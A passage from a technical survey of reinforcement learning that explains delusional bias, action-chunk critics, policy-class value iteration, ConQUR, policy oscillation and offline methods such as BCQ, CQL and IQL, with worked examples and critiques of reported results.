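Training may still fail to find or keep such a combination. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in a typical setup such as DQN on Atari, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. One reason is that training on a small batch changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch, an effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses. A value that has passed through many updates can therefore depend on choices from many past policies, and the current policy may make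 only some of them. If some setting of the weights could produce all of those choices, this isn't delusional bias in the strict sense, but the value has the same fault because it predicts the return of a policy the agent doesn't have.

The most direct evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who added a penalty for departing from the action choices used in the training targets. If delusional bias often harms deep networks, the penalty should raise scores. When it was applied to whole networks at one fixed strength, DQN and Double DQN each improved in 11 of 19 Atari games. Random differences alone would produce improvements in at least 11 games about a third of the time.

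The effect was clearer when Su and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a trained DQN and relearned that layer, which amounts to training a linear approximator. Scores rose by more than 1% in 35 of 59 games and fell by more than 1% in eight, compared with a similar search without the penalty. They take this as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. It is reasonable evidence for the last layer alone, though the penalty might also help by keeping the greedy policy steadier. It is still unclear how often the conflict matters in full-sized networks.

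### Blocks of actions learned from reactive behaviour

Some recent agents choose several actions at a time. A chunked critic estimates the value of a fixed block of h actions, called an action chunk, which the agent carries out without observing the states in between. Each target contains h real rewards before the next estimate, as in an n-step return. But the critic's estimate can again reflect behaviour that the policy can't produce.

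Suppose a robot has to catch a ball that rolls left or right with equal probability. In the recorded data, a demonstrator waits for one step, sees where the ball is going, and catches it every time for a reward of 1. The data contain two blocks of actions, "wait, then reach left" and "wait, then reach right", and a critic trained on them values each at 1 because each always succeeded. A robot that commits to either block before seeing where the ball is going catches it half the time, so the correct value is 0.5.

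Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-chunking*, analyse the gap between the value a critic learns in this way and the return the blocks earn. They first measure how much the data would change if someone replayed the recorded blocks blindly. For each starting state, they compare the states and actions in the data with those from the blind replay, at every step of the block. The data are weakly open-loop consistent with error ε if no event's probability differs by more than ε at any step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of the policy that imitates the recorded blocks is then off by at most

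γε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γʰ) ]

For blocks of five actions with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 17, compared with a largest possible return of 100. Li and colleagues construct tasks that reach the limit exactly, in both directions, so no better general guarantee is possible under this condition.

Choosing the highest-valued block makes the problem worse. For example, a demonstrator might occasionally try a risky shortcut, continuing if it works and turning back if it doesn't. The block "take the shortcut, then continue" then appears in the data only after a success. The critic's estimate doesn't separate this luck from the effect of the actions, so the block gets a high value and the agent prefers it. Because such blocks are rare, the data as a whole can still be weakly consistent. In the worst case, the agent loses almost half the largest possible return, however small ε is.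 A stronger condition, which applies the same limit to every block separately, rules this out and keeps the learned policy close to optimal when ε is small.

This error is like delusional bias in that the critic's value depends on a set of choices the policy can't make. No policy committed to whole blocks can "reach left if the ball went left, and right if it went right." Lu and colleagues note that restrictions on the policy can cause delusion even when the values themselves aren't approximated. The impossible combination in Q-learning comes from taking the maximum separately in different states, whereas in chunking it was possible for the demonstrator and is already in the data. The error in chunking therefore arises even without a maximum. Li and colleagues compare the error to confounding in statistics, where a hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome. Here the hidden variable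 is whatever the demonstrator saw during the block.

Even a correct critic can't recover the reward an agent loses by not reacting. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy restricted to blocks generally earns no more than the best policy that can react at every step. In the ball example, a reactive robot earns 1 and a committed one earns at most 0.5.

The agent can recover some of this by carrying out only the first action of its chosen block and then choosing again. Li and colleagues tested this with blocks of five actions. A simulated humanoid's success rate in a large maze rose from 48% to 80%, but results on two button puzzles didn't improve. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) found that choosing again at every step made little difference on average over 21 environments, though the effect varied between them. These success rates don't show whether the values became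 more accurate. An agent that chooses again at every step also no longer follows the blocks that the critic scored. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the consistency condition to blocks of varying length.

### Signs and a test

One warning sign of delusional bias is a greedy rollout that starts a valuable plan and then abandons it, like the agent that takes a₂ twice and stops in s₃. Another is a pair of state-action values whose updates repeatedly undo each other. A gap between Q-values and returns that persists despite double targets and more data is also suggestive. A small gap doesn't rule out the bias, as we saw in the example with a forecast of 0.279 and a return of 0.3.

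A researcher can test for this problem directly by recording the next state and the chosen next action each time training computes a target. The recording has to happen during training because the final network may no longer make those choices. The researcher can then collect the choices behind a suspicious value and check whether a single setting of the parameters would produce them all.

For a linear approximator, a standard linear program settles the question. It looks for parameters that make each recorded action beat every alternative in its state by a margin of at least 1. (Any positive margin would do, since scaling up the parameters scales the margin too.) For a₂ in s₂ and s₃, the conditions are

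0.8θ₁ ≥ 1 and −θ₁ ≥ 1

which no θ₁ satisfies. The margin is essential. Su and colleagues' penalty adds up the amounts by which other actions' values exceed the recorded one's, and they treat a minimum of zero as proof of consistency. But θ₁ = 0 makes all the actions tie in both states, so the penalty is zero even though the choices conflict.

For a neural network, an evaluator can train a copy to reproduce the recorded choices, again with a margin. If the copy succeeds, the choices are consistent, and any remaining error has another cause. Failure is harder to interpret, because the training may have missed a solution. Lu and colleagues note that checking consistency exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Failure is stronger evidence of inconsistency if it recurs from several different starting weights. The evidence is also stronger if a larger network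 can reproduce the same choices, especially if an agent retrained with that network no longer has the suspicious value.

With action chunks, the evaluator can test the data instead of the network. It can restart a simulator from a recorded state, replay the recorded chunk without reacting to what happens, and compare the average result with the average in the data for the same state and chunk. It should start with the chunks that have the highest estimated values, because chunks whose recorded results were lucky are concentrated there.

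## Training methods that keep values consistent with a realizable policy

Delusional bias arises because Q-learning chooses the maximizing next action separately for each target and doesn't record the choices that earlier values depend on. Lu and colleagues remove the bias with policy-class value iteration, which keeps this record by storing several values for each state-action pair, each with the set of parameters for which it is correct.

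### Policy-class value iteration

Lu and colleagues call such a set of parameters an information set. Each parameter setting θ has one greedy policy, so we can describe a set by the greedy choices its members share, as in "every θ that chooses a₂ in s₄".

The algorithm keeps two tables. The first holds the value of taking action a in state s once and then following the greedy policy for θ. It covers every θ, including those whose policy would not take a in s. The second table keeps only the sets whose policies do take a in s. A backup, meaning an update that carries value from the next states to an earlier one, has three steps:

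1. Look up the sets and values for each possible next state in the second table.
2. If there are several possible next states, take one set from each and find their overlap. The overlap gets the reward plus the discounted average of the sets' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If the sets don't overlap, no policy belongs to all of them, and the algorithm drops the combination.
3. Store the results in the first table. Then copy to the second table the part of each set whose policies take a in s. If that part is empty, the value goes no further.

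None of these steps takes a maximum over actions. Once the values stop changing, the algorithm finds the set with the highest value at the start state and returns any θ from it.

In the four-state problem, no greedy policy takes a₂ in both s₂ and s₃. The algorithm works backwards from s₄ and fills the second table as follows.

| State | Greedy choices that define the set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s₄ | a₂ in s₄ | 2 |
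| s₄ | a₁ in s₄ | 0 |
| s₃ | a₂ in s₃, a₂ in s₄ | 2 |
| s₃ | a₂ in s₃, a₁ in s₄ | 0 |
| s₃ | a₁ in s₃ | 0 |
| s₂ | a₂ in s₂, a₁ in s₃ | 0 |
| s₂ | a₁ in s₂ | 0 |
| s₁ | a₁ in s₁, a₂ in s₄ | 0.5 |
| s₁ | a₁ in s₁, a₁ in s₄ | 0.3 |
| s₁ | a₂ in s₁ (two sets) | 0 |

The backup for a₂ in s₃ copies both values from s₄ and adds the condition "a₂ in s₃" to each value's set. The backup for a₂ in s₂ then copies all three values from s₃ and tries to add "a₂ in s₂". Two of the sets already require a₂ in s₃, which is incompatible with the new condition, so they become empty. The backup therefore drops the value of 2, which ordinary Q-learning would have passed on.

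The backup for a₁ in s₁ uses s₄ directly, because a₁ leads there with probability 0.1. If the agent takes a₂ in s₄, the value of a₁ in s₁ is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, the highest at the start state. That set includes θ = (−2, 0.5), whose greedy policy is the best realizable one.

The first table still gives a₂ in s₂ a value of 2 for this policy, which is correct for an agent that takes a₂ there by accident. The algorithm doesn't use this figure to value s₂, because the policy takes a₁ there.

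### Learning from samples

Policy-class value iteration needs the transition probabilities. The sampled version, policy-class Q-learning, makes one correction for each observed transition (s, a, r, s′):

Q(s, a; X) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a; X) + α [ r + γ V(s′; X) ]

Here X is an information set, and V(s′; X) is the value stored for s′ under the policies in X. If those policies choose different actions in s′, the algorithm first splits X. A single transition therefore updates the values of many policies, each with its own next action. This resembles running Sarsa separately for every realizable policy, except that all of them can learn from the same off-policy data.

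Lu and colleagues also tried a version in which each set has its own linear approximator instead of a table. On the four-state problem, with random exploration, it ended with eight sets, one for each realizable policy out of the 16 possible. Six of these eight policies have a nonzero θ₁, and the other two depend on how the agent breaks ties. The approximator for the best set learned parameters of about (−2, 0.5).

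That result corrects the agent's forecast of its return as well as its policy. When a single approximator learned from consistent targets, the agent earned 0.5 but predicted only 0.282. With a separate approximator for each set, it predicts 0.5 and correctly values a₂ in s₄ at 2. Its values for actions the policy doesn't take can still be wrong. For example, it values a₁ in s₄ at 0.5, although that action earns nothing.

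### The guarantee and its cost

When values are stored in tables, policy-class value iteration converges to the exact value of every realizable policy, so the policy it returns is the best in the class. The same holds for policy-class Q-learning under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. The approximator only determines which policies are allowed, and the guarantee also holds for any other restriction on policies. One reviewer of the paper by Lu and colleagues suggested using the method when computing power is plentiful during training but scarce afterwards, as on a cheap device that can only hold a small policy.

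The number of information sets can't exceed the number of realizable policies. The 4 × 4 grid described earlier has about 4.3 billion possible policies, but with four features, Lu and colleagues' formula allows at most 3.5 million realizable ones. On the 5 × 5 grid with five features, the limit is about 610 million. The method may need far fewer sets, since it splits them only where the next state makes a difference.

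For a linear approximator, the running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions only if the number of features is fixed. That number appears in the exponent, so adding a few features can make the method impractical. The algorithm must also check whether each set is empty, and this consistency check is NP-hard for neural networks.

The polynomial running time is consistent with Marek Petrik's earlier result that it is NP-complete to decide whether a linear approximator can achieve a small worst-case Bellman error, because policy-class value iteration doesn't try to minimize that error. Lu and colleagues expect its values to often have a larger Bellman error than those of ordinary methods. Ordinary targets include the values of action combinations that the agent can't carry out, so matching them closely is of little use.

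In the grid-world test, where the ordinary methods earned nothing in 19 of 20 trials, both policy-class methods came close to the best possible return, and the sampled version needed less time and memory. The sampled version learned from 60-step episodes in which the agent explored 70% of the time. All the methods used the same random features in each trial, so the ordinary methods did not fail because their features were worse. However, the policy-class methods stored values in tables, which may have helped them.

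For larger problems, Lu and colleagues suggested keeping only the most promising sets, each with its own approximator. A later transition may then fit none of the remaining sets. The algorithm can ignore that transition and lose data, or merge sets and allow some inconsistency back in. They also suggested using a single approximator and making the choices consistent only within each batch. They had not tested these ideas on large problems, and one reviewer advised cutting much of this discussion for lack of evidence.

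### ConQUR's penalty

Two years later, Su and colleagues turned these suggestions into ConQUR, a method for deep Q-learning. It encourages consistency with a penalty instead of enforcing it. During training, the algorithm records each next state s′ and the action a that the target assumed there. The penalty for one record is

C(s′, a) = Σₐ′ max(0, Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, a))

which adds up the amounts by which other actions now have higher values than the recorded one. The training loss becomes the usual squared error plus λ times the sum of these penalties. If the recorded action has a value of 5.0 and two others have 4.6 and 5.3, the penalty is 0.3. It falls to zero once the recorded action is at least level with the best.

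The four-state problem shows how this can help. Earlier, an update for a₂ in s₂ moved θ from (−0.3, 0.28) to about (−0.257, 0.28), so that a₁ overtook a₂ in s₄. Suppose a previous target had assumed a₂ in s₄. The values there are now 0.257 for a₂ and 0.28 for a₁, so the penalty is 0.023. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, one step down the penalty's gradient lowers both parameters by 0.05, giving (−0.307, 0.23). The agent then prefers a₂ in s₄ again. (The update formula printed in the paper adds the penalty's gradient, which would make the penalty larger. An implementation should subtract it.)

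Su and colleagues first tested the penalty by itself on 19 Atari games. They recorded choices only from the current batch and raised λ gradually, reaching half its final value after two million steps. Without this gradual increase, the agent tended to keep poor choices from early in training. The penalty adds almost no computation.

A fixed λ of 0.5 improved DQN and Double DQN in 11 games each, which is weak evidence. Su and colleagues also tried five penalty strengths and reported the best one for each game. By their listed scores, the best penalty beat no penalty in 15 of 19 games for DQN and 17 for Double DQN. But picking the best of five noisy scores causes the same upward error as taking the maximum of noisy Q-values. If the penalty did nothing and all six versions of an agent differed only by luck, the version without a penalty would come first in a sixth of the games. The best of the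 other five would beat it in the rest, or about 16 of 19, which is close to the reported results.

Some individual gains are harder to attribute to luck. The best penalty raised the Gravitar score by 44% for DQN and 47% for Double DQN, and the Zaxxon score by 90% for DQN and 33% for Double DQN.

### ConQUR's search

The penalty applies whether or not the recorded choices were good. An early choice may rule out a better combination later, and a stronger penalty makes that mistake harder to undo. ConQUR therefore trains several approximators at once, each with its own record of choices.

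At certain points the algorithm copies the best approximators, and each copy samples its next actions instead of always using the one with the highest value. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choices are. With τ = 1 and two actions valued at 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen. The copies then train for nine batches with ordinary maximum targets and the penalty, and the algorithm copies the best ones again. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of approximators.

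ConQUR scores the approximators by their training loss, which is the Bellman error plus the penalty, because running their policies would take a lot of computation. Bellman error can be a poor guide to value error, but it worked reasonably well here. Scoring by the loss led to a higher final game score than scoring by rollouts in five of the nine games tested.

On the four-state problem, Su and colleagues report that ConQUR finds the best realizable policy. For Atari, they took DQNs trained on 200 million frames and retrained only the last layer for 4 million frames, using 16 approximators. Across 59 games, the average score was 189% higher than that of the original networks.

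That average overstates the benefit of consistency. The largest reported gains were 35 times the original score in Venture and 23 times in Elevator Action. But the paper's results list the original score as zero in both games, so these multiples have no clear meaning. Retraining 16 copies of the last layer also helps, even without any attempt at consistency. In Tutankham, 16 ordinary DQNs raised the best score from 36 to 221, and ConQUR raised it to 253.

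These 16 ordinary DQNs, which Su and colleagues call "multi-DQN", are the fairer comparison. They started from the same trained network and used the same amount of data, but had neither the penalty nor the search. With λ = 10, the results over five runs were:

| ConQUR's score compared with multi-DQN | Games |
|---|---|
| At least 10% higher | 16 |
| 1% to 10% higher | 19 |
| Within 1% | 16 |
| More than 1% lower | 8 |

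A split of 35 gains and eight losses would almost never happen by chance. Su and colleagues report an average gain of 24.5%, compared with 19.6% when both methods used eight approximators. Stronger penalties didn't always help. In Alien, raising λ from 1 to 10 improved the score, but raising it further reduced it. In Atlantis, every increase made the agent perform worse.

### Whether a better score proves delusion

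Su and colleagues take ConQUR's gains as evidence of delusional bias, especially in the last-layer experiment, where the other layers are frozen and so the gains cannot come from learning better features. But the penalty and the search could each raise scores for reasons unrelated to delusional bias.

The test of the penalty alone gives a reason to doubt that the penalty works by reducing delusion. As Su and colleagues note in an appendix, DQN's target network makes consistent choices between copies because it is a single network. The penalty used only the current batch, so for DQN it could not have been resolving conflicts among the recorded choices. It discouraged the current network from departing from the target network's greedy policy. That might reduce delusion, because the values also depend on choices by earlier target networks, but it might only make the policy change less often.

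At the fixed strength, the penalty improved DQN and Double DQN in the same number of games. If it worked by resolving conflicts between recorded action choices, one might expect it to help Double DQN more. Double DQN picks actions with the current network, which changes at every update, so its recorded choices can conflict more easily.

In the last-layer experiment, the records covered all earlier batches, so real conflicts were more likely. But multi-DQN lacked both the search and the penalty, and the search can help by copying good approximators and discarding bad ones. A version with the search but no penalty would have separated the two effects. The differences between λ = 1 and λ = 10 suggest that the penalty matters in some games, but they don't explain why.

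A more convincing experiment would apply the linear program described earlier to the last layer's recorded choices to detect conflicts directly. If delusional bias explains the gains, they should be largest in the games with the most conflicts, and a penalty that merely keeps the policy steady should help less. Comparing Q-values with achieved returns would also be useful. Su and colleagues report game scores, which show that agents often played better but not whether their Q-values became more accurate.

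### Searching for a policy directly

Policy gradient methods avoid the conflict by changing the policy's parameters without first estimating the best values. The policy is usually random, so π(a | s; θ) is the probability of taking action a in state s. After an episode, a basic version makes this update for every action taken:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

where G is the return from that point on. Actions followed by high returns become more likely. One policy with one setting of θ produced the whole episode, so G can't include a combination of choices that the policy is unable to make. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, give this on-policy learning as the reason their own policy gradient method avoids delusional bias.

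A stochastic policy also changes which combinations of actions are possible. Suppose the agent in the four-state problem uses the same linear approximator but picks a₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(Q(a₁) − Q(a₂))). With θ = (−0.24, −10), it almost always takes a₂ in s₁ and s₄, and takes it 45% of the time in s₂ and 56% in s₃. It therefore collects the reward of 2 in about a quarter of episodes, and its average return is 0.506, slightly more than the best greedy policy's 0.5.

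The case for this approach is older than the term "delusional bias". In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), first published in 2000, Baxter and Bartlett argue that improving the return itself is more direct, because a greedy policy depends only on how the values rank the actions. The policy has to be random because a greedy policy switches abruptly from one action to another as θ changes, so its return has no useful gradient.

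Following the policy gradient gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy in the class. Baxter and Bartlett prove that their gradient estimates converge, but following the gradient only leads to a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy. The estimates are also noisy. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm reduces the noise by giving less credit to actions taken long before a reward, which makes the estimated gradient less accurate. The basic method also needs new episodes after each change to the policy, whereas Q-learning can keep reusing old data.

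Exploration is another weakness. If a reward comes only after 20 correct choices between two actions, a random policy finds it about once in a million episodes, and until then the gradient gives no direction. Agarwal and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the data required grows exponentially with the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration has the same problem, so this is a disadvantage only against methods that explore deliberately. The algorithm Agarwal and colleagues propose keeps a collection of earlier policies to reach distant parts of the environment, and rewards the agent for going beyond them. In the settings they analyse, the data it needs grows only polynomially.

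A basic policy gradient method doesn't predict the policy's return. An evaluator has to estimate it by averaging the returns from test episodes or by training a value network on the policy's own data. That network can still have ordinary approximation errors, but its targets use the policy's own next actions, so they aren't based on a better combination of actions than the policy can produce.

### Later use

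The reviewers of the 2018 paper by Lu and colleagues praised the idea, and one called it potentially ground-breaking. But they doubted that the algorithms would scale, and one hoped for more practical work to follow. ConQUR, which shares three authors with the original paper, is the main attempt at this. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one for papers from 2021 onwards and one from 2024 onwards, found no other group that had used or replicated either method. The searches didn't follow citation lists, so they may have missed some groups.

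The idea still appears in the literature. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, cite Lu and colleagues for one of the biases that can prevent Q-learning from learning, but study only overestimation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word "delusion" differently, to mean planning towards states that a model has hallucinated. This is a fault in the agent's model of the world rather than a limit on its policy class.

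## Wrong values for actions the agent rarely or never takes

Some of an agent's value estimates may have almost no data behind them, even when a single policy can make all the choices behind the agent's values. Training fits the estimates to the states and actions in the data, but the agent chooses actions by comparing them with alternatives, including ones it rarely tries. Its estimates for those rare actions depend mostly on how the approximator generalizes. An error in one of them can change what the agent does, even if every estimate for its current behaviour is exact.

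### Three examples with exact evaluation

Young and Sutton show this with an agent that makes a single choice. From state A it goes left, through B and D, or right, through C and E. Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. The approximator must give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

The agent repeats two steps. It evaluates its current policy by fitting the values to the true returns, without bootstrapping, in the states that policy visits. It then compares the values of B and C and switches to the path with the higher value. Each path visits only one state from each pair, so the fit is perfect every time. The examples differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path.

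| Example | True values of B, D | True values of C, E | Estimates for B, C after going left | Estimates for B, C after going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Start-dependent | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Worst-case | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 |

In the alternating example, an agent that goes left learns correctly that D is worth 1. C shares that value and B is worth 0, so the agent switches to the right. There it learns that E is worth 3, which also raises B to 3, so it switches back to the left and the cycle repeats forever.

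In the start-dependent example, whichever path the agent takes looks better to it. An agent that starts with a random policy settles on the left path if that policy goes right at most a quarter of the time, and on the right path otherwise.

In the worst-case example, the agent always ends up going left. The policy of going right is realizable, and the approximator can evaluate it exactly, but evaluating it exactly raises B to 3, which makes the agent stop going right. This problem is closely related to delusional bias, although here neither policy combines incompatible actions.

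An ordinary rollout wouldn't reveal the problem, because the worst-case agent predicts a return of 0 and gets 0. It wrongly values C at −1, when C is worth 2. Exact values in the visited states therefore don't guarantee a good policy.

### Policy oscillation in learning agents

Researchers already knew about this alternating behaviour, called policy oscillation. Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration can switch between policies forever, and he showed in 2001 that its parameters still stay in a bounded region. Dimitri Bertsekas pointed out in 2011 that oscillation is common to a wide class of methods that alternate evaluation with greedy improvement. It remained unclear how bad the resulting policies could be. The worst-case example shows that an agent can settle permanently on the worst policy available.

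Learning gradually doesn't prevent this. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times on each example, and all three methods consistently went left in the worst-case example. Q-learning at first moved towards the better path, then moved away from it as its estimates improved. In the alternating example, Q-learning kept switching, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two paths. The values of B and C are equal when the agent goes right half the time, which gives an average reward of 1, half the achievable maximum.

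They also trained DQN on versions of the examples in which every state has its own input. With four hidden units, it learned good policies in all three examples, though very slowly in the worst-case one. With two hidden units, most of the 30 runs on the worst-case example settled on the inferior path, and seven kept switching. On the start-dependent example, the smaller network eventually escaped the inferior path in every run.

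A larger network can therefore solve the problem in a small task. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a modern agent's parameters can take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. Success on Atari may therefore not predict success on tasks that are much larger than the network.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

The agent in these examples can try the other path, but in offline reinforcement learning an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions and can't try new actions. Offline learning is useful when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as it often is in robotics. The behaviour policy is the policy that collected the data.

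Each record supplies a reward and a next state, but the Q-learning target also needs the value of the best next action, and the dataset may not contain that action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error. For example, in the bus-engine data with no replacements at high mileage, one wrong value for the missing action made the other three values wrong by 7 to 9.

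Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but the agent favours actions with positive errors, as with maximization bias. An offline agent can't correct these errors by trying the actions, and bootstrapping spreads them to the estimated values of actions that are in the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with DDPG, an actor-critic method, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. One agent acted and collected data, while a second agent trained on the data without acting. They compared three kinds of data:

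- a million steps from an agent that explored with a lot of noise throughout its training
- a million steps from an agent that was already trained
- a growing buffer from which both agents learned at the same time

The passive agent did much worse than the active one in every case, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When the passive agent learned from an already trained agent's data, it soon came to prefer actions that the trained agent had not taken.

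The shared-buffer experiment gives the strongest evidence. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the passive agent did much worse in every trial, so poor data alone can't explain its failure. The active agent could test the actions it overrated, but the passive agent's overrated actions were tested only if the active agent happened to take them. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of missing actions from the deadly triad, because the passive agent's data were also more off-policy.

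Extrapolation error also has sources other than missing actions. A dataset may contain too few samples of an action's random outcomes to show how often each occurs. Training also gives the most weight to transitions that are common in the data, even if the new policy would rarely encounter them.

### Restricting the agent to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a fix, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which takes the maximum only over actions that resemble recorded ones. BCQ trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the data. To choose an action, it samples several candidates from this model, adjusts each one slightly, and picks the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ copies the data if it uses one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments grow.

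The restricted version of Q-learning finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions if a table stores the values, the environment isn't random and the data consist of complete episodes. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In the robot experiments, BCQ's values were stable, and it matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, including one where the demonstrator had acted at random 30% of the time. But BCQ also gives extra weight to the lower of two value networks' estimates, so the restriction may not be the only reason for these results.

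*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games with data from a single policy. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that collected the data, and a version of BCQ did best. The strongest algorithms also had stable value estimates.

Restricting an agent to recorded actions can make its forecast accurate without making its policy good. In the bus-engine data, keeping the engine is the only recorded action at high mileage, so a manager under this restriction never replaces an engine. Starting from a low-mileage engine, the manager correctly predicts earning 3.45, but the best policy would earn 5.34.

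### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allows any action but penalizes high values for actions that are rare in the data. For each state, it adds this penalty to the usual squared error:

λ [ log Σₐ e^Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions ]

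When one action's Q-value is much higher than the others in a state, the logarithm is close to that value. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the highest values, while the second term raises the values of recorded actions. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A simpler version with a table shows how much each value changes. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a | s), and a makes up a share β(a | s) of the recorded actions in that state, then each update sets the estimate below its target by

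λ [ π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 ]

Suppose the policy takes each of two actions half the time, but one makes up 10% of the data and the other 90%. The update sets the rare action's value 4λ below its target and the common action's value 0.44λ above its target. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value drops by 1.78λ. If the same thing happens in every state and γ = 0.99, bootstrapping increases the total drop to 178λ.

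Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL keeps its estimate of the policy's average value in each recorded state at or below the true value, provided the penalty is strong enough to outweigh sampling error. The Q-values of individual actions aren't all too low. The proof covers tables, linear approximators and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

On three Hopper datasets, they also compared the predicted values with the discounted returns the policies achieved. The table shows the predicted value minus the return.

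| Method | Medium data | Mixed data | Medium and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −7.5 | −10.9 | −43.2 |
| CQL without the term that raises recorded actions | −157 | −22.9 | −151 |
| BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data | 4.3 | 1,399 | 65.9 |
| Lowest of 20 value networks | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| Lowest of 2 value networks | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |

Taking the lowest estimate from several networks is a common defence against maximization bias, but here even 20 networks left huge overestimates. If none of them has any data on an action, they can all overrate it. CQL's errors are far smaller and are underestimates, but a researcher who needs an accurate forecast would still have to correct for an error of −43.

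### Learning without querying unseen actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never uses the value of an unrecorded action during training. IQL learns a separate state value V(s) by minimizing its squared error against the Q-values of recorded actions. The error has weight τ when the Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is an ordinary average of those Q-values, as in Sarsa. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

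Take a state where one recorded action is worth 10 and the other is worth 0:

| Share of the good action in the data | V(s), τ = 0.5 | V(s), τ = 0.7 | V(s), τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 5 |

IQL then fits the Q-value to the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over random outcomes. If IQL applied the uneven weights directly to these targets, it would overvalue actions that happened to have lucky outcomes.

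Finally, IQL trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on those whose Q-values are furthest above V(s). IQL learns the values without this policy, so V(s) doesn't necessarily predict the policy's return. In the table's last row with τ = 0.9, V(s) is 5, but a policy that almost always takes the good action would earn nearly 10. Rollouts can therefore show a gap between V(s) and the actual return even when training has worked as designed.

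Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the benefit of a high τ in a U-shaped maze, using a dataset of one optimal path and 99 random ones. A method that evaluated the behaviour policy, then improved on it a single time, learned values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 learned values close to the optimal ones.

### Which repairs have held up

In the original comparison, IQL and CQL had similar total scores on nine datasets of simulated walking and running (692.4 and 698.5). On six maze datasets, where the agent has to join parts of different recorded routes, IQL scored 378.0 and CQL 303.6.

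Later results are less clear, partly because researchers often choose an "offline" algorithm's settings by running many trained policies in the real task, as Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. They compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, counting every test episode used to choose settings. No algorithm did well throughout. ReBRAC, an actor-critic method that penalizes departures from recorded actions, performed best on five datasets for at least some number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their combined algorithm because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity.

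They then replaced ReBRAC's plain copying of recorded actions with IQL's weighted copying. The combination beat ReBRAC on six datasets and IQL on seven, regardless of the number of test episodes. This result supports staying close to the recorded actions while favouring the better ones.

The tests also showed a form of maximization bias in choosing between policies. Some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. A few more test episodes made the selection procedure more likely to pick one of these because of a lucky episode, so extra testing temporarily made the choice worse.

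CQL does better in some other comparisons. In an ablation with default settings, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that IQL was more robust overall, but that CQL generally performed about as well and did clearly better in two environments. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) used each method's values to adjust the actions of a policy that could no longer be trained. The adjusted policy beat the original in four of 12 cases with CQL and five with IQL. These studies compare scores, so they don't show which method predicts its own return most accurately.

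### What pessimism costs

Pessimism discourages an agent from taking untested actions, including good ones. If the data contain no engine replacements and nothing similar to learn from, the agent can't learn from a penalty that replacing a high-mileage engine is worth 4.31. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that this drawback is greatest when the dataset is small or doesn't cover what the best policy would do.

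The right amount of pessimism also varies. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots and found that CQL performed worse as the share of random data rose. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) improved both CQL and a simpler method by varying the strength of the penalty by state.

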